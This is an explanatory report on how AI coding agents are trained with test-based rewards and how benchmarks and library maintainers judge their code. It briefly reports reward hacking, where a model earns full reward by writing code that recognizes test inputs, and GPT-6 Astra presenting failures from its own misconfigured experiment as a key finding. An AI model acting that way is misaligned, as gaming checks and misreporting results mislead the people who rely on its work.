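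2. They pick a past change that fixed a bug, restore the code to its state before the fix, and set aside the tests that only the fixed version passes.
3. The model receives a description of the bug and works on it as an agent. It makes several separate attempts.
4. The computer runs the hidden tests on each attempt. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails.
5. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

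The container, the task and the tests together form a training environment, and a company repeats the cycle over many thousands of them. In one widely used method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, each attempt counts in proportion to how far it beat the others:

*A* = (*r* − mean of *r*) / (standard deviation of *r*)

Here *r* is an attempt's reward and *A* is its advantage, which sets the direction and size of the adjustment. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successes get an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures get −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task.

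That is a serious obstacle for rare languages. The models that had hardly seen Gleam or MoonBit passed at most 1% of the harder tests. At 1%, about 92% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success and be wasted. The same models passed more than 25% after further training on a small amount of code, and at that rate 90% of groups would contain both a success and a failure. Reinforcement learning therefore improves a weak skill, but some other kind of training has to create that skill first.

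Reinforcement learning also teaches few facts directly, because a reward only makes the model more likely to repeat a function name that it guessed or looked up. But training can teach habits that work with any library, such as checking the installed version, reading the source code and rerunning the tests. In NovelAPIBench, training made a model better at using documentation for unfamiliar functions, but the model still failed almost every task without documentation. If the habits carry over as well as this result suggests, the money that companies spend on Python tasks also improves their agents' work with libraries they weren't trained on.

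### Which tools suit this kind of training

Training a model by rewarding it for passing tests depends on being able to install a project and run its tests thousands of times unattended. A pure Python library that installs with one command and has tests that finish in ten seconds is ideal. A library that needs a paid cloud account, a rare chip or a licensed database costs far more to run, and code that controls factory machinery may need a simulator. Many small projects have few tests or none, so a wrong solution could earn the full reward. A model can also earn it without doing the job, for example by writing code that recognizes the test inputs.

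Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a public collection of this kind in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. They spent about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time to get 2,438 usable tasks from 11 popular, well-maintained Python repositories, or about five minutes of labor and four processor-hours per task. Later teams automated more of the work and added other languages, and a current agent can probably do most of the setup itself.

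The result is a bias toward code that a computer can check, even in less popular languages such as Lean, where models have succeeded. Models could learn a new language better than its age suggests if it has a strict compiler and clear error messages. Thorsten Ball, a programmer who writes a newsletter, has asked whether people will design languages so that machines can generate and verify millions of lines of training code. COBOL is in the opposite position because a great deal of its valuable code sits inside banks, along with the data needed to test it.

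### Will companies pay to fill the gaps?

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. That is more than a fifth of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, though it would cover office tasks as well as code. AI companies also pay contractors for tasks and solutions written by experienced programmers. They don't publish how they divide the money among languages, so the claim that they will pay to fill gaps in rare ones is an inference.

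A rough calculation shows how far that reasoning holds. Suppose an AI company earns $15 billion a year from coding, about what TickerTrends estimated for Claude Code in August, and that this revenue is spread across 500,000 packages in the 1/rank pattern. Suppose also that filling the gap for a package raises spending on work with that package by 10%.

| Package's rank | Yearly revenue linked to it | Yearly gain from filling the gap |
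|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.1 billion | $110 million |
| 1,000 | $1.1 million | $110,000 |
| 10,000 | $110,000 | $11,000 |
| 100,000 | $11,000 | $1,100 |

If good training tasks cost $20,000 per package, they would pay for themselves within a year for about the top 5,500 packages, which are only 1.1% of all packages but account for 67% of use. If agents could build the tasks for $1,000 per package, the same would be true for about the top 110,000, which account for 89% of use. Commercial incentives are therefore strong enough to cover any reasonable list of major libraries, but probably not most of the long tail unless the tasks become nearly free to build.

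The calculation relies on crude assumptions. Programs use several libraries, so nobody can assign revenue to a single package, and models already handle the top packages so well that a 10% gain there is unlikely. The calculation also assumes that a company knows where its gaps are, but companies compete on published benchmarks, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers only nine languages. NVIDIA's model, which did well in Python but failed almost completely in Rust, shows how uneven the results can be when a company concentrates on one language.

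### Why coding skill stayed in general-purpose models

If coding earns so much, a company might be expected to sell a model just for coding, as OpenAI did at first. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. A version of Codex powered the first GitHub Copilot.

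OpenAI soon used its specialized coding models to build general ones. It based several of its GPT-3.5 models on a later Codex model, code-davinci-002, and the first ChatGPT came from the GPT-3.5 series. In March 2023 OpenAI withdrew general access to the old Codex models and directed programmers to its chat models, which by then wrote code well enough to replace them.

OpenAI reused the Codex name for a product in 2025. In April it released Codex CLI, an agent that runs in a programmer's command line, and in May it released a version that runs on OpenAI's own computers. The May version used codex-1, a variant of the general reasoning model o3 with extra training in software engineering. In September OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a variant of the general model GPT-5 specialized for coding.

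Codex grew slowly at first. It had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026), a Chinese history of the product. In February OpenAI released a desktop app and the model GPT-5.3 Codex. An April update called "Codex for (almost) Everything" let the agent operate other programs on the user's computer. On 9 July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop app, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. Codex is now a way to use OpenAI's main models, and the separate coding model has largely disappeared.

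Anthropic reached a similar arrangement from the opposite starting point. It released previews of Claude Code in February 2025 and Cowork in January 2026. Cowork reads files, navigates applications and carries out multi-step tasks while "the underlying code is abstracted away", according to the prospectus quoted by Rijo. In September 2026 Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat assistant.

Those products suggest one reason why coding skill stays in the general model. An agent that prepares a spreadsheet or sorts a thousand files often does it by writing a program, so coding skill earns money from people who never see any code. A coding agent also needs general knowledge, because a request to fix a payroll program can involve tax rules and an unclear email from the accountant. Training on code may also improve a model's other skills. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024)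 found that adding code to pretraining improved models' reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2%, compared with training on text alone.

Specialized models still exist, such as Cursor's Composer 2.5, which scored well below Anthropic's models on SWE-bench Multilingual. A smaller model of this kind can be worth having because it costs less to run. But among the most capable models, commercial incentives have most helped the part of the prediction that requires a single general-purpose assistant to do the programming.

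### When popularity feeds itself

The opposite argument is that a feedback loop widens the gaps. Models write code with the tools they saw most in training. Users accept those choices, so new projects use the same tools, and the next generation of models learns from those projects. Less public code is then written with a new library than otherwise would be, and models stay bad at it. Ball asked, without offering data, whether any new language would ever reach the mainstream under these conditions, and whether popular libraries would become "even more dominant because they're in the training sets".

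There is good evidence that models favor established libraries. When researchers left the choice open, models mostly picked Flask for web servers and never used Polars, a newer data library. The evidence is mixed on whether users follow these choices. In the yearly survey by the Python Software Foundation and JetBrains, the share of Python developers who use FastAPI, Flask's newer rival, rose from 29% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. ChatGPT was already popular then, but programmers still made most of these decisions themselves. Agents now make more of them, so the survey doesn't show whether newer libraries will keep gaining users.

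New languages have also kept growing. Gleam's GitHub repositories increased fivefold in sixteen months while models could barely write it, though it started from a tiny base and might have grown faster without AI. In August 2025, TypeScript overtook Python and JavaScript as the most used language on GitHub. GitHub attributed this partly to AI, because type declarations catch many of a model's mistakes. If GitHub is right, models can move programmers toward tools that work well with AI as well as toward tools that are already popular.

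Whether the loop delays a new library or shuts it out depends on how models choose libraries. Suppose models choose the library for half of all suitable projects, and people, who choose for the other half, pick the new one 30% of the time. At first the models never pick it, so its share is 15%. If the next generation of models picks libraries in proportion to their use, it picks the new one 15% of the time, and the total share rises to 22.5%. The share then approaches 30% over later generations. If every generation instead picks the most popular library, the new one stays at 15%.

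Models in the library study were closer to the second case. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored PyTorch for deep learning and GPT-4o-mini favored TensorFlow, which suggests that training decisions matter as well as the amount of public code. A company could also change a model's habits deliberately. The last step of the loop, in which fewer projects lead to weaker models, follows from the evidence that a model's skill depends on the amount of public code. No study has yet followed a real library through the whole loop.

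### What happens to open-source projects

A broader worry is that people may stop producing libraries. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of this in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*. Vibe coding means letting an AI agent build software while the user reads little or none of the code. In their account, an agent makes open-source packages easier to use, which helps everyone who builds on them. But the user no longer reads the documentation, reports bugs or learns who wrote the package, and many maintainers depend on that attention for their reputation, consulting work or sales.

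In the model, a developer first pays to create a package and only then discovers how good it is. Releasing it has a further cost, so the developer shares it only if the expected rewards are high enough. A user's expected benefit from all the shared packages is

𝒰 = *q̄* · *u* · *m*^(1/σ)

where *q̄* is their average quality, *u* is how easy they are to use, *m* is how many there are, and σ is how readily one package can substitute for another. AI raises *u*. If it also reduces the rewards for sharing, *m* and *q̄* fall. Taking σ = 2 for illustration, a halving of *m* cuts the benefit by 29%, and *u* would have to rise by 41% to make up for it. With σ = 5 a rise of 15% would be enough.

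"Vibe Coding Kills Open Source," by Koren and colleagues, concludes that if maintainers earn only from direct contact with users, more vibe coding leaves everyone worse off in the long run despite higher productivity. The title overstates this result, which depends on that condition. In a variant where only professional developers use AI and the public still uses the software directly, more packages appear and their average quality rises. Koren and colleagues also calculate that maintainers' income per user would have to stay very close to current levels to avoid a large decline.

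These conclusions come from a model, but some of its assumptions rest on data. The clearest evidence comes from Tailwind CSS, a popular framework for styling web pages. Its npm downloads kept rising, but visits to its documentation fell by about 40% from early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, according to its creator, Adam Wathan. This is only one company, and fewer documentation visits may not be the only cause of the lost revenue, because Tailwind sells ready-made page components and an assistant can now write similar ones on request.

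Many important libraries are also paid for in other ways. Meta started PyTorch because it needed the library itself, and Koren and colleagues cite a figure that large businesses accounted for over 69% of the open-source services market in 2022. Small independent projects are more exposed. It would be a loss if fewer of them appeared, even though the breadth part of the prediction would become easier to meet because assistants would have fewer libraries to master.

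#### Stack Overflow

Question-and-answer sites gave early models unusually useful text, because each page paired a problem in plain language with working code and often an error message. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% compared with similar sites whose users had little access to ChatGPT. Koren and colleagues treat this as causal evidence, and the comparison with other sites makes it much stronger evidence than the decline alone. Traffic has continued to fall sharply since.

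The study found that the drop in questions was larger for the most widely used languages. Models already had plenty of examples in those languages, which complicates the argument that the decline widens the gap. A new library is in a worse position, because it may never build up a public archive of solved problems now that many of them come up in private sessions with an assistant. The AI company may be able to learn from some of those sessions, depending on its terms and the user's settings, but its competitors and the library's author usually can't.

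#### The burden on maintainers

Code and bug reports that AI makes easy to produce also take up maintainers' time. *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?* (Shah and Oram, November 2026) describes complaints from project maintainers, particularly in open source, about the burden of AI-assisted programming. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, said that about one in five security reports that year looked like worthless AI output, and only about one in twenty of all reports described a real vulnerability. Curl stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026.

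Stenberg has also received useful reports made with AI tools. In September 2025 a security researcher sent him a long list of real faults, which led to about 50 fixes. The list was useful because somebody competent had checked the AI output first. One project's figures can't establish how maintainers in general are doing, and a small project with a single volunteer may get neither the flood of reports nor the useful ones.

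### Who might pay for the long tail

Library authors have begun to help models directly by writing guides for them. Vercel's guide for Next.js and Google's for its Gemini API both raised pass rates sharply. An author can write such a guide in days, without waiting for a new model or for thousands of public examples. These guides are the best-supported response to the loop, although both companies are large and tested their own products.

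Helping AI assistants use a library can hurt its author's income. In January 2026 a contributor proposed a version of Tailwind's documentation for language models. Adam Wathan, Tailwind's creator, declined to add it because people discover Tailwind's paid products through the documentation. He had just laid off three quarters of the engineering team. After the news spread, several companies that benefit from Tailwind, including Google and Vercel, offered to sponsor it. Such sponsorship could replace lost sales for a famous project, but a library with a few hundred users will attract little of it.

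Another reply is that AI makes new tools easier to create. One programmer with an agent can write a library, its tests, its examples and a guide to switching from an older rival. Other agents can then use all of this material. PyPI's rapid growth is consistent with this, but the number of new packages is little guide to their quality or to how many will still have a maintainer in two years. For now, the claim that easier coding will offset the maintainers' losses rests mostly on reasoning rather than evidence.

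The calculation by rank undervalues some specialized tools that have few users but very large budgets behind them. Anthropic has nearly 2,000 customers that pay at least $1 million a year and 250 that pay at least $10 million, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Its five largest customers provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A chip design company that works in Verilog and spends $10 million a year has a better chance of getting training tasks for Verilog than ten thousand hobbyists have of getting them for a favorite language they share.

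AI companies do notice less common languages with rich customers, as COBOL shows. In February 2026 Anthropic promoted Claude Code as a way to modernize old COBOL systems, and shares of IBM, which earns a good deal from the computers that run them, fell by about 13% in a day. This is evidence of demand and of investors' expectations, but it doesn't show how well the model writes COBOL. Rich customers can also supply what public data lacks, including private code, real test cases and specialists to judge the results. University laboratories and volunteer projects that depend on equally obscure libraries can't provide these, so their most realistic hope is an agent that reads documentation well.

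## Does the code meet the standard of an expert?

An agent that reads a library's documentation well can call every function correctly and still write a change that the library's maintainers would reject. In one study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed their tests. The models in that study are now more than a year old, and newer ones score higher on similar measures. But in October 2026 the best score on a benchmark built around maintainers' standards was only 45.5%.

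### What tests leave out

Epoch AI explains that a patch for a SWE-bench task has to pass both the tests that failed because of the bug and the tests that passed before the change. A patch can pass all of these tests and still have serious faults that they don't cover.

Security holes are the most dangerous of the flaws that tests can miss. Suppose an agent writes a function that finds a customer by pasting the name directly into a database command. Tests with "Smith" and "García" pass, but an attacker who types database code into the name field may be able to read the whole customer table.

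Poor maintainability causes no failures at first. If an agent copies an online shop's discount rule into three files, the shop charges the right prices until somebody changes the rule in only two of them. An agent might also ignore a project's conventions by adding a new date library when the project already uses another, which gives the maintainers two packages to keep up to date for the same job.

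Test results are also weak evidence of how well a model interprets a vague request, because benchmark prompts usually specify exactly what the tests will check. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the model must write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analyzing networks. The prompt names the version to match, lists the features to leave out and requires a speedup of at least 5,000 times. A colleague would be more likely to say only that the code is too slow.

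### What maintainers rejected

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how much these faults matter to library maintainers. METR paid four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx (which generates documentation) and pytest (which runs tests) to review 296 AI patches for their own projects. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

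Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31 to check whether the tests were too strict, and found a valid patch among them for only one of 27 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They did not know which patches came from people.

Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this correction, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower before it.

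The 68% figure means that reviewers who know a project well would send back about a third of the human code already in it, though they judged those patches to be 90% of the way to an acceptable change on average. A model could therefore be as expert as the people who wrote these libraries and still have many of its patches returned.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting AI patches:

- The code was verbose or did not follow the project's standards.
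- The patch broke something else.
- The patch did not properly fix the problem, although the tests had passed.

On many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's code passed them and failed only on quality. Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

The study put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, while a human contributor would read the review and revise the patch. METR expects that better prompts would fix many of the quality problems, and it does not claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do. The study was lenient in other ways, because maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally demand, and the changes were small, averaging 17 lines in the human versions.

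METR also estimated that maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the uncertainty was large and the difference mostly disappeared when METR counted only the leading models.

Models have seen a huge amount of code that uses scikit-learn and pytest, so unfamiliarity with these libraries probably doesn't explain most of the rejections. Changing a library's own code requires knowledge that its users don't need, such as how its internal parts fit together. But an agent can read that code, and many of the complaints were about style and standards visible in the surrounding files.

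### Harder tests

SWE-bench Verified, the source of METR's tasks, can no longer separate the best models. Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% in June 2026, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A group of 93 software developers checked the benchmark's 500 Python tasks, with three people reading each one. Even so, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors, and labels the benchmark "Flawed". A perfect programmer who failed every faulty task would score between 90% and 95%.

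Contamination may also raise scores, as on SWE-bench Multilingual, because the fixes are public. When Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes each project's later history and cuts off the internet so an agent can't look up the answer, but it can't remove what a model memorized in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because leading models could reproduce some of the human fixes from memory.

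SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in 2025, has longer tasks and more protection against memorization. It contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and the reference solutions average more than 100 lines. Some of the tasks come from startups' private code, and the public ones come from projects whose licenses discourage companies from training on them. Its latest widely reported scores are from June 2026, in The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*:

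| Model | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% |

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer, so these figures probably understate what current models can do. The benchmark also judges code only by tests, so it misses the same problems as SWE-bench Verified.

Both benchmarks start from an existing project whose structure, data formats and libraries other people have chosen. In ProgramBench, which the SWE-bench team released in May 2026, models must write substantial programs from scratch and make those choices themselves. These are some of the most consequential decisions an experienced programmer makes. A bad choice of structure may not affect how the finished program behaves, so even a perfect score for behavior would not show whether anyone could maintain the program.

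FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley, compares agents directly with specialists. According to *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark's creators took 48 published computer science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without the internet, to write better code.

| Model | Tasks passed, out of 48 |
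|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 |

Because there were only 48 tasks, Opus 5.5's true success rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 72%, so the order of these models is uncertain. The agents also had some advantages over the original researchers. They knew a solution existed, and the code around the gap showed what form it had to take. Researchers also often stop improving their code once it proves their paper's point. The results are still strong evidence of expert ability on problems where a computer can measure success.

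### Would a maintainer merge it?

FrontierCode grades the qualities that those tests miss. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the agent has to work out the rest from the project.

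| What FrontierCode checks | How |
|---|---|
| Correct behavior | Tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names the agent chose |
| No damage elsewhere, clean build | The project's own build and style checks |
| Useful tests from the agent | The agent's tests must fail on the original, faulty code |
| Limited scope | Rules on which files the agent may change and by how much |
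| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with the maintainer's written criteria |

Some of the criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. Because no patch can score more than 100%, a model's average score can't be higher than the share of its patches that meet every blocker.

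One task shows how strict a blocker can be. The agent had to add a function called LOG_WARNING to a C++ project and use it for every warning message. Some messages have several lines. In simplified form, the maintainer wanted the first version below, and Claude Opus 4.8 kept writing the second:

```cpp
// The maintainer's version
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Claude Opus 4.8's version
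LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because LOG_WARNING currently writes to std::cerr, the standard channel for errors. If somebody later makes LOG_WARNING write to a file, the second version will split each message between the file and the screen. Tests of the current behavior would not find this fault. A more lenient reviewer might have merged the patch and left a comment, but it scored zero under FrontierCode's rules.

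Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026, with tasks from 55% more repositories, larger changes and 43% more blockers. Version 2.0 also put more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one function and a similar function nearby has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
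| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

These results do not include Fable 5.2, which came out two weeks later, or GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 5.5's average score was 45.5%, and that average can't exceed the share of its attempts that cleared every blocker, so the share must be at least 45.5%.

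The models were within 11 points of each other on version 1.1 and are 28 points apart on version 2.0. Part of the wider spread may come from adding blockers, which lowers weaker models' pass rates proportionally more even if the new blockers are no harder than the old. A model that clears each blocker 95% of the time, independently, clears all of 10 blockers 60% of the time and all of 14 blockers 49% of the time. For a model that clears each one 90% of the time, the rate falls from 35% to 23%, a much larger proportional loss.

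Gemini 4 Argon was almost level with Opus 5.5 on FrontierCS 2 but 19 points behind it on FrontierCode 2.0. The first benchmark seems to measure whether a model can find a faster algorithm for a stated problem, and the second whether it can make a change that suits somebody else's project. GPT-6.2 Astra is also uneven. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first over 11 fields of professional work but called it bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, led Epoch's overall index but scored 164 on the software engineering part, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

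FrontierCode also has weaknesses. A language model judges the code quality, and outsiders cannot check the tasks because Cognition keeps them private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info". Cognition has not published a score for human programmers. In 80% of the version 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because reviewers found faults in the original. Some of the merged human patches would therefore probably lose points, so 100% is a higher standard than these projects apply in practice.

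Scores on this kind of benchmark can rise quickly. On the 50 hardest tasks of the first version, Opus 4.8 led with 13.4% when Cognition published the results on 8 June 2026. Fable 5 scored 29.3% the same month. Fable 5 also scored 65.5% to Opus 4.8's 45.3% on APEX-SWE, which tests how well models connect software systems and diagnose faults, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

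### How long a task can a model finish?

METR's best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes. METR estimates it in four steps:

1. It collects tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can score.
2. It pays people with relevant skills to do them and records their times.
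3. It runs the model on each task several times.
4. It fits a curve to the results and finds the length at which the success rate is 50%.

The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%.

In March 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, meaning it succeeded half the time on tasks of that length. It succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. This implies a β of about 1, so doubling a task's length roughly halves the odds of success. At that rate, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 7 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 36 seconds. An employer who needs reliable work would care more about these shorter task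 lengths than about the one-hour horizon.

METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later models beat that trend. In February 2026 it estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because few of METR's tasks were long enough for the model to fail, which makes it hard to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Developers have released much stronger models since then. In the MirrorCode run, Claude Opus 4.7 did work that would have taken a person weeks, which suggests that horizons on easily checked programming are now far longer.

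Stricter grading would shorten these time horizons. If reviewers accept three quarters of the work that passes the tests, a model has to pass 67% of the time for half of its work to be acceptable. With a β of 1, it passes that often only on tasks half as long. If reviewers accept just half of the passing work, as METR's maintainers roughly did, the model would have to pass every time, and no task is short enough for that. The horizon also combines many kinds of work, with no breakdown by language or library.

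### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI gave models its own staff's work and graded the results by hand to try to avoid the limits of automatic grading. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center.

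Most of the tasks are research and communication. An earlier round in October had 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Others included planning a research project and running a pilot experiment. Coding is mainly a way to complete these tasks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the models were better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at open-ended ones. In the research tasks of the November round, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

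A score of 82% may overstate how much of the job a model can do. Hong and colleagues point out that the requirements it meets may be the easy ones, and that a manager would have sent back all of this work. But no model met the standard on any task partly because of how Epoch chooses tasks. In October it dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch removes each task that a model masters, the remaining tasks will always look unsolved.

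### Proofs instead of tests

Testing can't cover every input. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need 585 years to go through them. Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every input. A small checking program confirms each step, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

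Formal proofs about software used to require rare expertise and great patience. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. For some of them, Claude first had to fix bugs it found. Bertrand Meyer had predicted in the early days of ChatGPT that unreliable AI code would revive interest in verification, but in this project AI also did the verification.

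Each proof guarantees only what its specification states, which can be narrow. In one case, Claude proved that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is valuable because exploiting memory errors is one of the most common ways to take over a computer. But the proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs with several parts running at once, or other ways of using the library.

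Code without memory errors can still give wrong answers. The Bloom filter that GPT-4 wrote for antirez, with two hash functions instead of four, could have passed a proof of memory safety and still given too many false positives. A proof would have ruled that out only if someone had included the 5% limit in the specification. Proofs also depend on assumptions about the compiler and the chip, and they don't show that a library is easy to maintain or does what its users need.

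### Is coding solved?

Cognition argues that software engineering by agents "remains far from solved". In its experience with Devin, models have trouble working out what the user wants, respecting unstated constraints and foreseeing the long-term effects of a change, so people have to step in.

Many good programmers nevertheless delegate nearly all of their coding. In January 2024 antirez had found models of little use for C, but two years later he wrote that for most projects it no longer made sense to write the code yourself, except for fun. He has no obvious reason to exaggerate. The other examples come from Anthropic, which profits from such stories. The engineers there whom Amodei described only edit what the model produces. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) profiles Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, who considers Fable 5 the first model he would trust to run overnight.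 Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 took a day to update a 50-million-line Ruby codebase at the payments company Stripe, which would have taken a team over two months.

Alberti is also one of FrontierCode's creators. His two positions are compatible because FrontierCode grades a first attempt, while a programmer who delegates can look at that attempt, explain what is wrong and ask for another. If each attempt had an independent 45% chance of being acceptable, at least one of three would succeed 83% of the time, and good feedback should raise that figure. The programmer still has to recognize which attempt is acceptable. Antirez can do that in C because he has written it for decades. His experience shows that an expert can stop writing code by hand, but it is weaker evidence that a beginner with the same model would produce equally good software.

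Programmers who delegate to agents also argue that maintainers' standards reflect human limits. Duplicated code is dangerous because people forget where the copies are, but an agent can find all of them in seconds. An agent could also repair every badly split warning message on the day somebody changed LOG_WARNING. METR itself expects that standards may shift as agents write and review more code. The objection is reasonable for some of the quality criteria, but it doesn't apply to security holes or to a program that solves the wrong problem.

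#### Knowing the library and knowing what to build

A programmer can know a library well and still solve the wrong problem. Suppose a hospital asks for a program that predicts which patients will return within a month. The usual way to test such a program with scikit-learn is to call train_test_split, which sets aside a random part of the records. If some patients have several records, the same person can end up in both the training and test data. Every call is correct and the code runs, but the program can then recognize patients instead of learning what makes people return, so its accuracy looks much better than it will be with new patients.

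Scikit-learn's GroupShuffleSplit keeps each patient's records together when splitting the data. A current model very likely has the library knowledge to use it, but recognizing the need for it also takes judgment about the problem, because someone has to notice that the records belong to repeat patients and that this matters.

GPT-6 Astra made a similar mistake in Epoch's October tests, when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. The experiment's code worked as written, but Astra allowed the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

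Models have even more difficulty when they must decide what is worth trying. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique to match one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Coding ability was probably not the main obstacle, given that agents in FrontierCS 2 beat published researchers' code on up to 28 of 48 tasks when someone else had chosen the problem and the measure of success.

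## Is AI coding faster and cheaper than expert programmers?

An attempt at a benchmark task by a leading coding agent costs from under $1 to $44 and usually takes less than an hour. An hour of an expert's time costs more than that. AI is therefore far cheaper and faster when a computer can check the result, as in the translation of Bun, a large program, in May 2026. When an expert has to study every attempt, most of the cost is the expert's time, and AI's advantage can disappear.

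### What a token costs

AI companies charge more per token for output, which the model writes, than for input, which it reads. Output includes the model's reasoning. An agent rereads most of its earlier work at every step, so companies cache that text and charge much less for rereading it.

| Price per million tokens | Input | Output | Cache reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | $10 | $50 | $1.00 |
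| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | $10 | $50 | $0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | $8 | $40 | $0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | $16 | $80 | Not listed |

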